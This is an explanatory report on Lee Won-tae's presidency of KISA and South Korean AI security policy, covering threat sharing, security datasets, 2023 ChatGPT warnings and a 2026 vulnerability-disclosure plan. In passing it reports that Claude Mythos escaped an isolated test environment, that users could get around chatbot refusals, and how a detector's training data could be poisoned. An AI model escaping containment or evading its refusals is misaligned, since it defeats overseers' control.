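# Lee Won-tae at the Korea Internet &amp; Security Agency: AI security policy since 2021

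## Lee Won-tae, KISA and the plan he set out in 2021

Lee Won-tae (이원태) is a South Korean researcher on information-society policy. From January 2021 to January 2024 he headed the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the public body that handles cyber incidents and security support for the private sector. By 2026 he was chairing the security special committee of the National AI Strategy Committee, which sets and coordinates AI policy across ministries. His term at KISA began almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and when he spoke of AI in 2021 he mostly meant a tool for catching attackers.

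### Career

Lee's earlier posts were in policy, law and ethics. He earned his master's and doctorate at Sogang University and became a research fellow at the Korea Information Society Development Institute, where he worked in a centre for policy on the "intelligent information society". In *Lee Won-tae, Research Fellow at the Korea Information Society Development Institute*, Jo also lists an advisory role at the Personal Information Protection Commission, a seat on the Presidential Policy Planning Committee and the vice presidency of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Law Association. In *Inauguration of Lee Won-tae as President of Korea Internet & Security Agency*, Cho adds the vice presidency of the Korea Internet Ethics Association.

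The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), which oversees KISA, announced Lee Won-tae's appointment as the agency's sixth president on 8 January 2021. His three-year term started the next day. Lee Sang-jung succeeded him on 18 January 2024. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sang-jung, Former Head of the Supreme Prosecutors' Office Cyber Investigation Division*, the new president had led that division and internet-crime teams at the Seoul Central District Prosecutors' Office.

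Lee Won-tae has since taught at Kookmin University as a specially appointed professor and has held a research professorship in cybersecurity at Ajou University. In April 2026 he received a state decoration for his work on ICT regulation for the AI era, personal data protection and private-sector cybersecurity policy, according to Kookmin University's *Awarded the Order of Civil Merit (Red Ribbon)* (2026). How much credit a KISA president can claim for private-sector cybersecurity policy depends on what the agency is allowed to do.

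### What KISA does, and who decides

KISA began as an information security centre that opened in April 1996. It took its present form in July 2009 and had about 800 staff in 2026. Most of its work is providing services. Paz, Tejerina and Kang (2024) write in *National Cybersecurity Law, Governance, and Infrastructure in the Republic of Korea* that the agency monitors internet traffic for abnormalities with telecoms operators, issues security recommendations and gives small businesses free tools for finding weaknesses in their websites. It runs "cyber shelters", which keep a service online while attackers flood it with junk traffic. It also answers a free telephone line, 118, for problems such as phishing and spam, trains about 1,500 security specialists a year, and exchanges threat information with companies through a system called C-TAS (Cyber Threat Analysis and Sharing). Some of its duties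 have little to do with attacks, such as managing the .kr domain. KISA's *Digital Safety* also lists promoting electronic documents and blockchain, and mediating disputes.

KISA's power to compel anyone is much smaller. Some activities do require its approval. Providers of electronic signatures, for instance, need it to obtain a certificate of compliance. KISA also certifies the security of internet-connected devices. But Paz and colleagues describe no general power to order a company to repair a weak system. In their account, the science ministry makes policy and sets guidelines for the private sector, under a network law that makes certain protective measures mandatory. The National Intelligence Service covers the public sector and may investigate there. The interior ministry is responsible for public institutions, the Financial Services Commission for finance, and the defence ministry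 for the armed forces. These responsibilities overlap, since KISA also does some of the day-to-day security monitoring for public agencies.

So a hacked online shop, a hacked bank and a hacked ministry fall to different authorities. This division still drew complaints in late 2026. At a parliamentary audit of KISA and its sister agencies on 15 October, the lawmaker Seo Cheon-ho objected that nobody was in overall command of the response to hacking (방, 2026, *서천호 의원 "민관 해킹 대응 국가컨트롤타워 없어"*, ZDNet Korea). On 3 November President Lee Jae-myung told his cabinet to seriously consider creating a cybersecurity "czar" body. 방 (2026), in *이 대통령, 사이버보안 차르 기구 구성 검토 지시*, linked the instruction to a run of hacks and to the five-month exposure online of a passenger list from the presidential aircraft.

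The science ministry also influences KISA's leadership. A committee recommended Lee Won-tae, and the science minister then proposed him. The agency's board includes officials from the ministry and the Personal Information Protection Commission, along with several professors. In August 2026 the board recommended dismissing the agency's head, Lee Sang-jung, alleging breaches of integrity rules and poor management. He told 방 (2026), in *KISA 이사회, 이상중 현 원장 해임 건의*, that what was visible was not everything. The country's president makes the final decision on a dismissal.

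As a rough rule, it is fair to hold a KISA president to a promise of a service that KISA itself will run, because keeping it is largely up to him. A promise about how manufacturers or app companies will behave depends on either their goodwill or the ministry's rules. In 2021 Lee had nothing like the authority that came with his later post. Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) explains that a presidential decree of 4 September 2025 gave the National AI Strategy Committee authority to deliberate and decide on coordination between ministries and to check whether they carry out AI policy.

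### Three meanings of "AI security"

"AI security" can mean at least three things, and a plan might cover only one of them.

AI for security means using AI to detect, analyse or predict cyberattacks. For example, Jo reported in *KISA Releases 'Malware Feature Information' to the Public* that KISA released data on the features of malicious software in June 2021 so that companies could apply AI to their own malware analysis.

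In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI, for example to write phishing messages or find flaws in software. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found a software vulnerability that people had missed for 27 years, according to 최 and 안 (2026) in *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야"*. An attacker who learns of such a flaw before a defender repairs it can break in. The science ministry and KISA had already listed attackers' use of generative AI first among the threats they expected in their joint outlook, KISA's *사이버 위협 전망* (2025).

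Securing AI systems means protecting the models, their training data and their permissions. For example, an attacker could add mislabelled samples to a malware detector's training data so that it classes one family of malware as harmless. The attack targets the defensive tool itself, and better threat detection elsewhere on the network may not reveal the problem.

### From the inaugural speech to the May briefing

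Lee's inaugural speech was broad. He spoke about KISA's role in completing the "4th Industrial Revolution" and the need to win the public's trust, and presented four management plans. The first was a digital safety net and the safe use and protection of personal information. The others were national digital competitiveness, social value and innovative management in a public institution, and a transparent management culture. Only the first is really about security, and AI is not among the four headings Cho lists. It would have been hard to judge a year later whether he had kept to any of these plans.

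He was far more specific on 21 May 2021, at a press briefing in KISA's Seoul office entitled "Digital Transformation and the Future of KISA". Koo, in *Korea Internet & Security Agency, "Strengthening Public-Private Cooperation"*, gives the fullest account. Lee said KISA had worked reactively, using conventional tools to detect and deal with intrusions after they had happened. During his term, he planned to build what he called a "digital threat immune system", which would cover every stage from blocking threats in advance through prevention, detection and response to recovery. AI and big data would supply the intelligence.

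The metaphor is helpful up to a point. An immune system lets some germs in, but it recognises those it has met before and reacts quickly. The equivalent for a country's networks is a record of past attacks that many organisations can use, and a way to act on it before the next victim is hit. That explains why so much of the briefing was about collecting and sharing data.

### Hyper Security+X

Lee called the wider model Hyper Security+X and described it as a "super-security concept". He divided it into three parts, immunity, resilience and foresight. Koo does not say what the X stood for or which measures belong to which part, though most fit one part better than the others.

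Lee planned to achieve immunity through what he called the internalization of information protection, which means building security into a product or service from the start so that attackers find fewer weaknesses to use. The measures that most closely matched this idea were for services that had grown during the pandemic as people did more business remotely. One was "My PC Care", a real-time remote security check for all citizens' PCs and internet-connected devices. Another was a joint effort with telecoms companies to examine mobile apps for vulnerabilities, alert operators and users, and help with improvements.

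Neither the remote check nor the app scheme is quite internalization. A remote check inspects a machine already in someone's home, so it finds problems rather than preventing them. The app scheme gets closer to the source, because a repair by the operator protects every user at once, but KISA would depend on operators to act on its advice. KISA's certification of connected devices and its test facilities for autonomous vehicles and smart factories fit the term better. Lee was not alone in this aim. Paz and colleagues describe a plan by the government as a whole to extend security certification and promote the internalization of security in devices.

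Lee described resilience as recovering quickly from damage. Two years later, in The Asia Business Daily's *Cybersecurity Requires Policy Approach... Focus on 'Resilience' After Hacking Attacks*, Yoon Ji-young, the head of KISA's legal research team, emphasised keeping essential functions of society going through a large attack. A hospital or a small manufacturer would need usable backups, a rehearsed way of restoring systems and somebody to call. Lee's regional measure would help with the last of these. He said that KISA's response system had centred on the Seoul area and that he would extend it nationwide, so that small and medium-sized firms elsewhere were no longer in a blind spot. Paz and colleagues later counted regional support centres in ten locations, including Gwangju and Busan.

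Nearby help probably shortens an outage, but this was the least detailed of the three parts. Lee presented regional support as a general safety net, and Koo reports no target for recovery times and no programme for backups.

Foresight meant using new technologies such as AI to predict attacks. KISA would first collect more threat information and build large datasets for separate sectors, then improve its analysis with what Lee called intelligent technologies. Companies would share and receive data through a "Cybersecurity Alliance", an enlarged version of C-TAS. If this worked, a pattern of attacks on a few data centres, for example, could serve as a warning to all the others before the attackers reached them.

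That would be valuable, but it is closer to fast detection and sharing than to prediction. A new kind of attack leaves no pattern in old data. To show that it could predict attacks, KISA would have had to record forecasts and compare them with what happened, and Lee did not mention doing so.

### What an outsider could check

Lee attached a date or a number to some of these promises and left others open.

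| Promise in May 2021 | Date or number | Could an outsider check it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Response system for the whole cycle, from blocking to recovery | During Lee's term, so by January 2024 | Only loosely, as he did not define a finished system |
| Remote security checks of PCs and connected devices | All citizens; no date | Yes, from figures on use |
| Diagnosis of mobile apps | None | Yes, if KISA publishes the number of apps and repairs |
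| Wider collection of threat data | Within 2021 | Partly, as he gave no starting figure |
| Better analysis and an "intelligent security framework" | By 2022 | Hardly, as almost any new software might qualify |
| Cybersecurity Alliance | More than 60 companies | Yes, by counting members |
| Regional support | Nationwide; no date | Yes, from the location of centres and the firms they help |
| More specialised university and graduate programmes | None | Yes, by counting programmes |

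This is a reasonable amount of detail for a press briefing, but every number measures activity. KISA could have signed up 60 companies and checked many PCs without making attacks rarer or recovery faster, and Lee set no goal for either.

Incident totals cannot easily fill the gap. KISA counted 1,887 intrusions in 2024 and 2,383 in 2025, a rise of about 26%, according to *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a roadmap from the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). Both years fall after Lee's term, and such counts also rise when more victims report. The roadmap's slogan is better evidence. It calls for a shift from responding to incidents to preventing them, which is very nearly what Lee announced in May 2021. Nearly five years later, the committee evidently thought the country still had to make that change.

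The 2021 briefing covered only the use of AI for security. AI-enabled attacks do not appear by name in Koo's account, although a system for spotting threats early would apply to them too. Lee proposed to put AI at the centre of national defence without discussing how to protect the models or the data they learned from. The omission is understandable, since few people outside the field were asking about this in May 2021, but none of the measures in the table would have addressed it even incidentally. The security of AI systems became a top priority later. In September 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted security as a basic principle at every stage from model development to operation, as 박 (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*. About a week earlier, Lee himself had named training data and the permissions of AI agents among the things to protect, in a post covered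 by 방 (2026) in *"공공AX 확산, 공통 보안기준 없으면 위험"*.

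## Using AI for defence: shared threat data, training datasets and an AI security industry

KISA could deliver the threat-data part of Lee's 2021 plan with less outside help than any other part. It had run C-TAS since August 2014 and already analysed attacks on private companies, but it still depended on those companies to report what they saw.

### How a warning spreads

Suppose an employee at a car-parts maker opens an infected attachment, and the PC starts contacting an unfamiliar web address. The firm's security staff notice the traffic and report the address to KISA. KISA checks that the address is malicious, looks for links to other reports and enters it in C-TAS in a standard format. Other members' systems collect the entry, and their firewalls block traffic to that address. If someone at another member firm opens the same attachment, the malware cannot reach the attacker for instructions.

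Security staff call such an address, or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, an "indicator of compromise". Yoon, Huh, Kim and colleagues (2023) write in *Measures to Spread Domestic Cyber Threat Information Sharing* that C-TAS members use the shared addresses to block traffic and features of the shared malware to update security products. KISA also texts members when they need to act urgently.

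This works well against an attacker who keeps using the same tools, and less well against one who rents a new address for each victim. It also depends on someone reporting the first attack. Yoon and colleagues write that companies are keen to receive information but reluctant to supply it, because they fear exposing a weakness or damaging their image. Security companies that monitor many clients' networks are well placed to spot attacks, but they worry that a client will sue them for passing on sensitive details.

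Many small firms lack the staff or equipment to use the shared threat data. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for 1,246 of the 1,383 hacking cases between 2019 and July 2021, according to KISA figures that Joselgina reported in Asia Economy. In 2022 the science ministry and KISA offered data backup to 5,000 small firms, with the state paying 90% of the cost up to a limit. This simpler help probably did small firms more good, because they could use it without knowing about C-TAS.

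### The Cybersecurity Alliance

Lee wanted his alliance of more than 60 companies to share better threat information, and to share it more widely. He told reporters that "the nature of the information will change significantly", according to Koo. Members would get the results of big data analysis instead of a compilation of past threats. For example, a compilation might list 500 addresses for a data centre to block, while an analysis might also show that one group was using them to exploit a flaw in a particular backup program, so staff would know what to repair.

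The Alliance probably never operated under that name. Yoon and colleagues reviewed the country's sharing schemes in December 2023, a month before Lee's term ended, and do not list it. They report that KISA turned C-TAS into an open system in December 2021 and began tailoring information to different readers, such as security staff and managers. By the end of 2022 the system had 2,161 member companies and about 425 million items. In June 2016 it had 112 companies and 201 million items, according to *KOSIGN*, a paper on a privately run sharing scheme.

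So KISA went far past 60 companies, but the better information is harder to find. Yoon and colleagues still list an excess of data among the main problems and propose AI analysis as a remedy, which is roughly what Lee had promised more than two years earlier. The industry has since tried to fill part of the gap itself. In June 2026 the Korea Information Security Industry Association (KISIA), which has about 340 members, launched a council to share information on AI-enabled attacks, as 김기찬 (2026) reported in *KISIA 회장 "한국, 보안 잘하는 나라...정부가 좋은 고객돼야"*.

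### 800 million training items

In June 2021, KISA released malware information for companies to use in their own AI. Jo reported that it described 72 features of malicious files, with examples, and that researchers could request the original samples. A month later, the agency launched a much larger project under a strategy it shared with the science ministry. Cha's *KISA Builds 800 Million Dataset Based on AI Security Core Technologies* gives the target as 400 million malware items and 400 million incident items by the end of the year.

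A malware item is a record of one file, which may be malicious or harmless. Each record has about 130 fields, according to *Building a Cyber Security AI Dataset for a Secure Digital Society* by Choi, Kim and Ryu (2023), who worked at KISA. Some fields describe the file's size and structure, and others describe what it does when an analyst runs it. Labels give the file's type and family. An incident item is typically a log entry from equipment such as a firewall. KISA's partners produced these entries by simulating spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a chosen victim, and supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software the victim trusts.

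The slides in KISA's *Cybersecurity AI Dataset* break down the first year's data:

| Part of the dataset | Items | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, by antivirus name | 300 million | More than 11,800 families |
| Malware, by attributes | 100 million | More than 3,717 groups of similar files or variants |
| Malware linked to recent events | 120,000 | 26 keywords |
| Incidents, for detection | 200 million | More than 17 kinds of normal or hostile action |
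| Incidents, by attack tactic | 100 million | More than 230 types |
| Re-enactments of recent incidents | 120 million | 15 scenarios |

The incident half of the data is less varied than its size suggests. Its 120 million items came from 15 scenarios, and one simulated attack can fill a log with thousands of lines. A detector trained on them would have many examples of those 15 scenarios but might learn little about other attacks.

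A consortium of antivirus and security-monitoring companies built the data with advice from outside experts. There was too much to label by hand, so analysts labelled a small "seed" set and AI labelled the rest. The software decided each file's type by comparing the names that about 50 antivirus products had given it. It also looked for coding habits in the program's instructions to identify the attackers, using a technique from the Korean company Sands Lab.

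One wrong seed could cause many records to be mislabelled. In the data on attack groups that KISA added in 2022, about 78,000 seeds were expanded into 100 million records, or roughly 1,300 per seed. Choi and colleagues usually followed connections no more than three steps from a seed, because the link weakens with distance.

KISA checked the data by training models on it and testing whether they were accurate enough. It also asked an outside organisation to review the format and labelling, and ran pilots with companies. Training a model is a weak check when some of the labels come from names assigned by antivirus products, because a model that has learned those products' mistakes will score well against labels that contain them.

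The pilots were a better test, and about 51 companies and institutions had taken part by December 2022. Game companies wanted to detect hacking tools that disrupted their games, while email providers wanted to catch new variants of malware. In one trial, three companies submitted about 258,000 unidentified malicious files, and a model identified the likely attackers. For the company that supplied files from email security, it attributed 40.8% of them to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a margin of error but do not estimate it, which would have been nearly impossible because nobody knew who had made the files. However, the participants said the model would save time in the first stage of analysis.

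KISA expanded the collection to about 1.4 billion items, including vulnerable source code. It also gave datasets to entrants in a yearly developer contest, which The Asia Business Daily's *The Gateway Opens for Cybersecurity AI Talent* (2023) described as the only one of its kind in the country.

### False alarms and old samples

To train a detector, engineers turn each record into numbers and treat its label as the right answer. The model predicts a label, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the model slightly. This process repeats over millions of records. The engineers then test the model on records they held back. The finished detector scores each new file, and the company chooses how high a score triggers an alarm.

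Even an accurate detector can be tiresome to use, because attacks are rare. Imagine a company that scans a million files a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are genuine is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the rate of false alarms on harmless files. Here it comes to about 9%. The company could demand a higher score before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more attacks. A training set can hide the problem if malicious files are much more common in it than in a company's ordinary traffic.

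The data's age is another problem. KISA's seeds on attack groups date from January 2018 to December 2022, so a model trained on them has no examples of a method that first appeared in 2023. Choi and colleagues argue that old data still helps because attackers have habits, much as a journalist returns to the same subjects and style. That argument is reasonable for a long-established group like Lazarus, but less convincing for a new group or an old one that has changed its tools.

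The usual remedy is to keep replacing the samples. *T9 Project's 3rd Attack Data (T9 Attack) and Cyber Threat Detection* (2025) describes how CSRC, a research centre at the South Korean science university KAIST, did this. The centre's third release added chains of linked attacks because intruders had moved on from exploiting one flaw at a time.

### Support for an AI security industry

KISA also tried to help companies turn this kind of technology into products and find buyers. With the science ministry, it held an AI Security Conference on 8 December 2022. Lim's *Korea Internet & Security Agency to Host 'AI Security Conference'* lists company presentations, a session for potential customers and 18 million won in prizes for three finalists. Lee said KISA would "continue to seek ways to develop markets and international cooperation" so that AI security products could spread. The morning seminar,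 "Repairing Artificial Intelligence!", included talks on trustworthy AI and tests of fairness. These talks came closer to the security of AI systems than anything in Lee's 2021 briefing, but judging by the seminar's titles, attacks on models were not the main subject.

On 11 May 2023 KISA signed an agreement with the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association to develop AI security technology, find promising companies, attract investment and win customers who could vouch for the products. Lee attended the signing. The Asia Business Daily's *Internet Promotion Agency and Artificial Intelligence Association Collaborate to Revitalize AI Security* quotes no remarks by him and gives no budget or target.

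Both measures were mainly industrial policy. Korean security firms may well deserve the support, but their growth alone does not make a small manufacturer in Gwangju safer.

Much larger sums were under discussion by July 2025, after attacks on SK Telecom and the bookseller YES24. Lee, by then a professor, joined a roundtable covered in Maeil Business Newspaper's *Experts call for 10% of Korea's AI investment to go to cybersecurity* (2025). Cho Young-chul, then president of KISIA, proposed spending at least 10% of a planned 100 trillion won AI investment on security. KISIA's members would presumably have supplied much of what the money bought. Ten trillion won is more than four times what 585 companies together spent on information security in 2024, according to The Korea Times (2025), though the government would probably have spread the spending over several years.

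Lee cited a 2021 US law that, as he described it, gives tax credits to power-grid projects with advanced security. He said the law is based on the premise that no system is perfectly secure, but that it rewards companies for making the greatest effort they can. In August 2026, he himself called for more security investment.

His successor gave the industry a bigger place inside KISA. A reorganisation on 9 February 2026 created an AI security industry headquarters to handle policy, technology, training and support for companies, DigitalToday reported. In May, KISA chose 18 projects by 50 companies to share 12 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KISA to Invest 12 Billion Won to Foster Companies* (2026). Money Today's *AI agent takes on hacker role* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI agents play the attacker in KISA's drills for companies, a job that human hackers had done.

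### A Korean security model

The science ministry has the most ambitious project. On 3 September 2026 it chose a consortium of 32 companies and institutions, led by Naver Cloud, to develop an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The government will provide up to 256 Nvidia B200 processors over ten months, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Naver is adding 4,000 of its own, worth about 200 billion won, as 장 (2026) reported in *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현*. The model is meant to be a shared base on which Korean companies can build services that find software flaws and automate the response to attacks, according to 최 (2026) in *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장*.

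Data may be the consortium's main advantage. One member, Wins Technet, will supply records of how different devices reacted to the same attack, including anonymised data captured during attacks, according to 김기찬 (2026) in *보안 특화모델 참여 보안기업들 "역할 아직 분배 안해"*. These records could help where KISA's simulated logs were weak. Another member, Sands Lab, whose technique helped to label KISA's datasets, also expects to provide data.

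Another member told 김기찬 that the goal was a "K-Mythos" to match models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Lee Yong-jun, a professor of hacking and security at Far East University, regretted the late start and worried that the global companies were pulling further ahead, but thought a Korean model could specialise in attacks by North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups and in protecting local industries such as chips and defence. Kim Seung-joo of Korea University wanted the government to be clearer about its purpose. He asked in 박 (2026), *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*, whether the aim was to use a Korean foundation model or to build a world-class security AI. These aims could conflict, because the best base model might be foreign.

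The model will also be expensive to maintain. The consortium has to pass a review after five months to keep its government processors for the remaining five, and attackers will keep changing their methods after the ten months end. An industry source cited in 김미정's *'국산 보안 AI' 업계 시각은* (2026) said the government should treat the model as something to keep running and updating rather than as an asset to own.

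### Did prevention work?

If Lee's promised shift to prevention had made successful attacks much rarer, companies might have reported fewer incidents.

| Year | Reports | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 603 | +44% |
| 2021 | 640 | +6% |
| 2022 | 1,142 | +78% |
| 2023 | 1,277 | +12% |
| 2024 | 1,887 | +48% |
| 2025 | 2,383 | +26% |

The 2020 figure is from Joselgina, who also counts 418 cases in 2019. The Asia Business Daily's *Cyber Intrusions Up 40% in First Half of Year* (2023) gives the next two figures, and its *Over 1,800 Cases Reported This Year, Setting a New Record* (2024) gives the 2023 total. Reports doubled between Lee's first year and his last, then rose a further 87% in the two years after he left.

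This is not evidence that prevention worked, but it does not show that defences got weaker either. The number of reports depends on how many attacks succeed and how many of those the victims notice and report. Better detection stops more attacks, but it also reveals intrusions that victims would otherwise have missed. Suppose there are 10,000 intrusions in a year and victims report 10% of them, so KISA counts 1,000. If intrusions fall to 8,000 while the reported share rises to 20%, KISA counts 1,600, even though companies are safer.

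Malware reports did fall. Half-yearly figures in Shin & Kim's *과기정통부 2025년 상반기 사이버위협 동향 발표* (2025) add up to 300 reports in 2023 and 229 in 2024, with 115 more in the first half of 2025. Over the same period, attacks that flood a service with traffic rose from 213 to 285, with 238 in the first half of 2025. Malware made up half of KISA's first dataset, so the fall is consistent with the data having helped, but attackers may simply have switched methods. Comparing companies that used KISA's data with similar companies that did not would provide much better evidence.

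The most damaging breaches began 15 months after Lee left. The roadmap from 국가인공지능전략위원회 lists breaches at the telecoms companies SK Telecom in April 2025 and KT in September, then at the online retailer Coupang in November. By then, his successor and the ministry had had time to change what he had built. KISA could not simply order these companies to repair their systems, and the companies set their own budgets. The 585 companies in The Korea Times's figures spent 0.13% of their revenue on information security in 2024.

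The dates are not conclusive, because an intruder can stay in a network for years before anyone notices. If one got in between 2021 and 2023, it is fair to ask why KISA's monitoring and C-TAS did not help reveal it. Even then, the company that ran the network would bear most of the responsibility.

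## Generative AI: from the 2023 ChatGPT warnings to the 2026 plan for reporting software flaws

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, Lee's last full year at KISA, the agency's staff began to warn about attackers using AI and how chatbots might harm people's privacy.

### Three warnings in 2023

Cha Yun-ho, the head of KISA's personal information investigation division, said in May 2023 that ChatGPT and similar services clearly put personal data at risk. KISA planned to prepare countermeasures for each stage of data handling with the Personal Information Protection Commission and announce them by the end of June. The Asia Business Daily's *KISA Measures to Address AI Personal Data Threats from ChatGPT* also reports that inadequate safety measures, such as weak encryption, made up 66% of the data-protection failures companies reported to KISA in 2022, and problems with breach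 notification 16%. The worry about ChatGPT was reasonable, but the figures do not measure how large the new problem was, because companies had these ordinary failings before ChatGPT.

The science ministry held a forum on 13 June to gather views before deciding on policy. Kim Jung-hee, KISA's director of future policy research, said generative AI had made hacking skills much easier to acquire. According to the Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Security Threats Require Simultaneous Regulation and Cooperation*, Kim added that phishing emails made up more than 74% of cyber threats in the public sector, and that the damage would be much greater if ChatGPT could write more convincing emails than people do. The 74% figure suggests that better phishing would do more harm, but it is not evidence that attackers were already using ChatGPT.

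Lee Sang-keun, a professor of information security at Korea University, said that users could get around a chatbot's refusal to provide harmful code. He also cited reports that people could extract names and phone numbers from the training data of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model.

The companies at the forum had mostly settled for restricting use. KT was discussing a separate ChatGPT space with Microsoft and telling employees to opt out of having their inputs used for training. Jung Il-ok of the security company Igloo wanted a small language model for security work that firms could run on their own computers without sending data outside. Baek reports in *Korea aims to tackle security threats posed by generative AI* that Jung also demonstrated a tool that combined Igloo's models with ChatGPT to assess threats. The vice minister, Park Yun-kyu, promised a safe environment and a better ability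 to respond, but his statement included no specific measures.

By 17 December the ministry and KISA, working with security companies including AhnLab, Microsoft and Mandiant, were forecasting a rise in crime using generative AI in 2024. They also expected covert attacks through software suppliers, more threats to industrial control systems, and possible attempts to disrupt the April general election. Most of the evidence in the Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Generative AI Security Threats Next Year* (2023) is about 2023 and does not separate AI from other causes. For example, phishing sites detected and blocked on portals and messengers rose from 4,206 to 7,534.

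Attackers needed no AI to cause some of the year's worst leaks. When they tried logins stolen from one site on other sites, they succeeded 0.3% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with a million stolen logins and a simple program can get into about 3,000 accounts. The outlook's discussion of such attacks included recent leaks of 780,000 records from the online retailer Interpark and 230,000 from the state job site Worknet.

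### Lee's own words and KISA's share

None of these press accounts quotes Lee Won-tae. His remark about finding markets for AI security products, made eight days after ChatGPT's release, was about using AI for defence. He was accountable for what KISA's staff said in 2023, but there is little basis for presenting their warnings as his own thinking.

The National Intelligence Service, not KISA, issued the June 2023 security guideline on using ChatGPT and similar tools. Under the guideline, users should not enter personal data or non-public work material, and should check the output before relying on it. For example, a civil servant could ask for help with the layout of a report without pasting in the report.

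KISA did a small share of the work on trustworthy AI. Under Lee, it hosted the December 2022 talks on trustworthiness and fairness, planned the privacy measures with the commission, and helped prepare the enforcement decree for an amended privacy law. That law introduced a right to respond to automated decisions, for example in recruitment. It also raised the maximum fine from 3% of related sales to 3% of total sales, which probably got more attention from companies than any guidance on chatbots.

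Other bodies did much of the ethics work. In August 2023 the internet industry's self-regulatory organisation, KISO (2023), published ethics guidelines for chatbots. It was concerned that people would depend too much on chatbots and that chatbots would repeat prejudice against vulnerable groups. Members such as Naver, Kakao and Scatter Lab apply the guidelines voluntarily. Lawyers, academics and an employee of the National Information Society Agency, another public body, wrote *생성형 AI윤리 가이드북* (2024), a guidebook that covers copyright, false information and misuse. KISA's job was security, so it did less on ethics than Lee's background in internet ethics and AI law might have suggested.

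### From better phishing to undiscovered flaws

The forecast for 2024 may have been slightly early. In their review of that year, the ministry and KISA chose to analyse phishing, attacks through software suppliers and ransomware. They expected attackers to begin using generative AI in earnest in 2025. In March 2025 the presidential Office of National Security brought together officials from seven agencies to discuss threats from AI, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025).

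The discussion changed in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic made available only to selected companies, through a project called Glasswing. Lee Sang-keun, who had spoken at the 2023 forum, gave the keynote at an emergency roundtable on 23 April. The Asia Business Daily's *Experts Unite in Calling for Urgent National-Level AI Security Infrastructure* reports that Mythos had found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Some had gone unnoticed for decades in operating systems and other core software. The model could also build tools to exploit the flaws it found, and in one demonstration it escaped an isolated test environment.

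This danger differed from the one KISA had stressed in 2023, when Kim was concerned that AI would make a familiar attack cheaper and more persuasive. Careful employees can still delete a well-written phishing email, but they cannot fix an unknown flaw in the mail server by being careful. Lee Sang-keun's 2023 remark about harmful code was closer to what followed, though he was talking about exploiting flaws, not discovering them in such numbers.

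He thought South Korea was badly placed because it was outside the international arrangements for sharing information about software flaws, its public and financial sectors were slow to install fixes, and it had too few specialists. Korean-language systems and non-standard software also created blind spots, presumably because foreign researchers and tools were less likely to examine them. Participants expected many flaws connected with Mythos to be made public in early July, and one proposal was to finish the most urgent checks by then. On 22 May the financial regulator met security chiefs from major financial companies to discuss Mythos, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman presides over meeting on cybersecurity risks* (2026).

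### How an outsider would report a flaw

Before the Mythos roundtable, the National AI Strategy Committee had already settled on one remedy in its roadmap of 25 February 2026. Outside researchers would be allowed to look for flaws in the systems of companies and public bodies, and the owners would have to fix any the researchers found.

South Korea's network law prohibits unauthorised entry to a network, even by someone who only wants to report a weakness. The science ministry and KISA therefore run a reward programme for flaws in products, but they cannot force a manufacturer to repair them. In 2025 people reported 2,525 flaws and received rewards for 781, but only three became public. According to KISA's figures in the roadmap from 국가인공지능전략위원회, 71 flaws became public in 2020, the year before Lee arrived, and 12 in 2022. The drop left outsiders with much less information during a term in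 which Lee had promised more sharing. It does not prove that repairs became rarer, because a manufacturer can repair a flaw without publishing it.

Suppose a bank joins the new scheme. It publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP), which lists the systems outsiders may test, what they must not do and how to report a flaw. A "white-hat" hacker, someone who looks for flaws to report them, finds one that lets a customer open another customer's statements, and sends the bank the details. The bank fixes the flaw and then agrees with the hacker on when to publish it. Specialists call this process coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Either side may remain anonymous.

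The roadmap gives 90 days from receipt as an example of a repair deadline. It would make repair and publication compulsory, which requires a change in the law. If a manufacturer misses a reasonable deadline, the committee's action plan would let the researcher publish limited details to reduce the harm. A small organisation could leave the first stage to KISA, which would receive and screen reports, pass on the real ones and help with repairs. The action plan also suggests that KISA manage the scheme and mediate between companies and researchers.

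Legal protection is the least settled part of the plan. In the pilot, people who find flaws depend on agreements with the participating organisations and on official interpretations of existing law. Later amendments would exempt people who follow a published policy from criminal, civil and administrative penalties, even if they accidentally encounter personal data. Until then, one organisation's permission does not bind anyone else. Microsoft warns researchers in its policy, which the roadmap summarises, that a third party may still take legal action if their work involves that party's systems.

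| Stage | Date | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Second half of 2026 | The science ministry leads for companies and the National Intelligence Service for public bodies |
| Wider voluntary use | To 2027 | Guidelines, draft amendments, and incentives such as lower fines after a breach |
| Legislation | As soon as possible; the action plan aims for 2027 | A duty for public bodies and strong incentives for companies |

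The committee justifies these measures by arguing that existing checks are too infrequent. KT, LG Uplus and Coupang all held the national security management certificate, which depends on a yearly checklist review, and all had security incidents. A checklist can confirm that a company has a procedure for installing software fixes, but hackers look for any server where someone forgot to install them.

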